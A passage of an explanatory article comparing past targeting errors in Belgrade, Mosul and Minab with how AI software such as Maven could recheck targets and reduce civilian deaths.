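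Another recent study found that trust in military AI depends on a person's predispositions, the perceived stakes and the information on the screen, according to an abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). This is a further reason not to assume an officer in an operations centre will behave like a cadet taking a 12-minute survey.

People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

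### The earlier wars, step by step

| Step | In the earlier wars | With software such as Maven | Does the precedent hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Commanders sometimes ran short, as over Kosovo | Software can suggest about 1,000 in a day | No, because a shortage of targets no longer limits the pace |
| Identifying them | One wrong entry could pass through several databases | Software may draw on the same databases | Yes |
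| Checking old files | Analysts could recheck only some | Software could recheck them all | No, if commanders use it this way |
| Estimating harm | Good figures for blast, poor ones for who was inside | Faster calculation, with the same doubt about who is inside | Mostly |
| Legal review | Lawyers depended on the file and often had little time | Lawyers face more files, though software can summarise them | Mostly |
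| Approval | Better information mattered more than higher rank | A person still decides, often from a file software helped to prepare | Yes |
| Counting the dead | The military missed many deaths | It also rarely discloses which strikes used AI | Yes |

Checking is the step that changes most. In 1999 the United States would have needed many more analysts to recheck every building on its target lists shortly before each attack. Software can compare old and new images of every target and search public records for each address. Analysts would then need to look only at the files it flagged.

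Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten buildings that have changed use. The software flags eight of them and mistakenly flags 50 other targets. Analysts now have 58 files to study instead of 1,000. At an hour per file, eight analysts could finish in one working day. They would still miss the two buildings that the software didn't flag, but without the software they might have missed all ten.

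This would also affect what the law counts as a feasible precaution. A commander whose software can check every planned target overnight has a weaker excuse for not checking one. This argument applies less well to a fleeting target, where there may be no older image to compare and no time for an analyst to follow up.

The benefit depends on how commanders use the time they save. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, commanders could keep many of the other 1,980 to verify targets, or they could cut the staff and strike more often. At the scale of the first day in Iran, lawyers would have only minutes for each target unless others had done most of the review in advance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a disagreement in the field between people who see AI as a way to reduce civilian deaths and those who think it cannot replace professional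 judgement. The campaigns in Somalia and Iran have so far provided little evidence that AI can reduce civilian deaths, but neither is known to have used software to recheck every target before a strike.

### Closer to Belgrade than to Mosul

The available evidence suggests that the Minab strike happened differently from the al-Jadida attack, in which an officer approved a target within minutes on limited information. Critics of fast, AI-assisted strikes often have cases like al-Jadida in mind.

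| | Chinese embassy, Belgrade | Al-Jadida, Mosul | School, Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of target | Planned | Dynamic | Planned |
| Time to check it | Weeks | About 24 minutes | Probably years |
| What staff did not know | They had the wrong building | More than 100 civilians were inside | The building had become a school |
| Where they could have found out | The telephone book, or people who knew the city | A view of the front of the house, or someone who had seen it | The 2019 note, newer images or business listings |

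Someone in US intelligence had noticed a problem before the strikes in Belgrade and Minab, but the information did not stop them. In both cases the databases had been wrong for years, and reviewers who trusted them had no obvious reason to look further. A more senior approving officer would probably have read the same file. At al-Jadida, no database could have listed the families, because they had moved into the house only days before.

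The errors in the two planned strikes also differed. In Belgrade an officer guessed the location of a real arms agency and chose the wrong building. At Minab the coordinates seem to have led to the intended building, but its description was out of date. Comparing old and new images might therefore have saved the school but not the embassy, which had been on its site for almost three years. Checking who occupied each address could have revealed both errors.

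In Mosul, waiting would have left Iraqi troops under fire or stopped their advance. No published evidence suggests that waiting would have done comparable harm at Minab. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, and they could have removed the school from the target list without delaying the other strikes.
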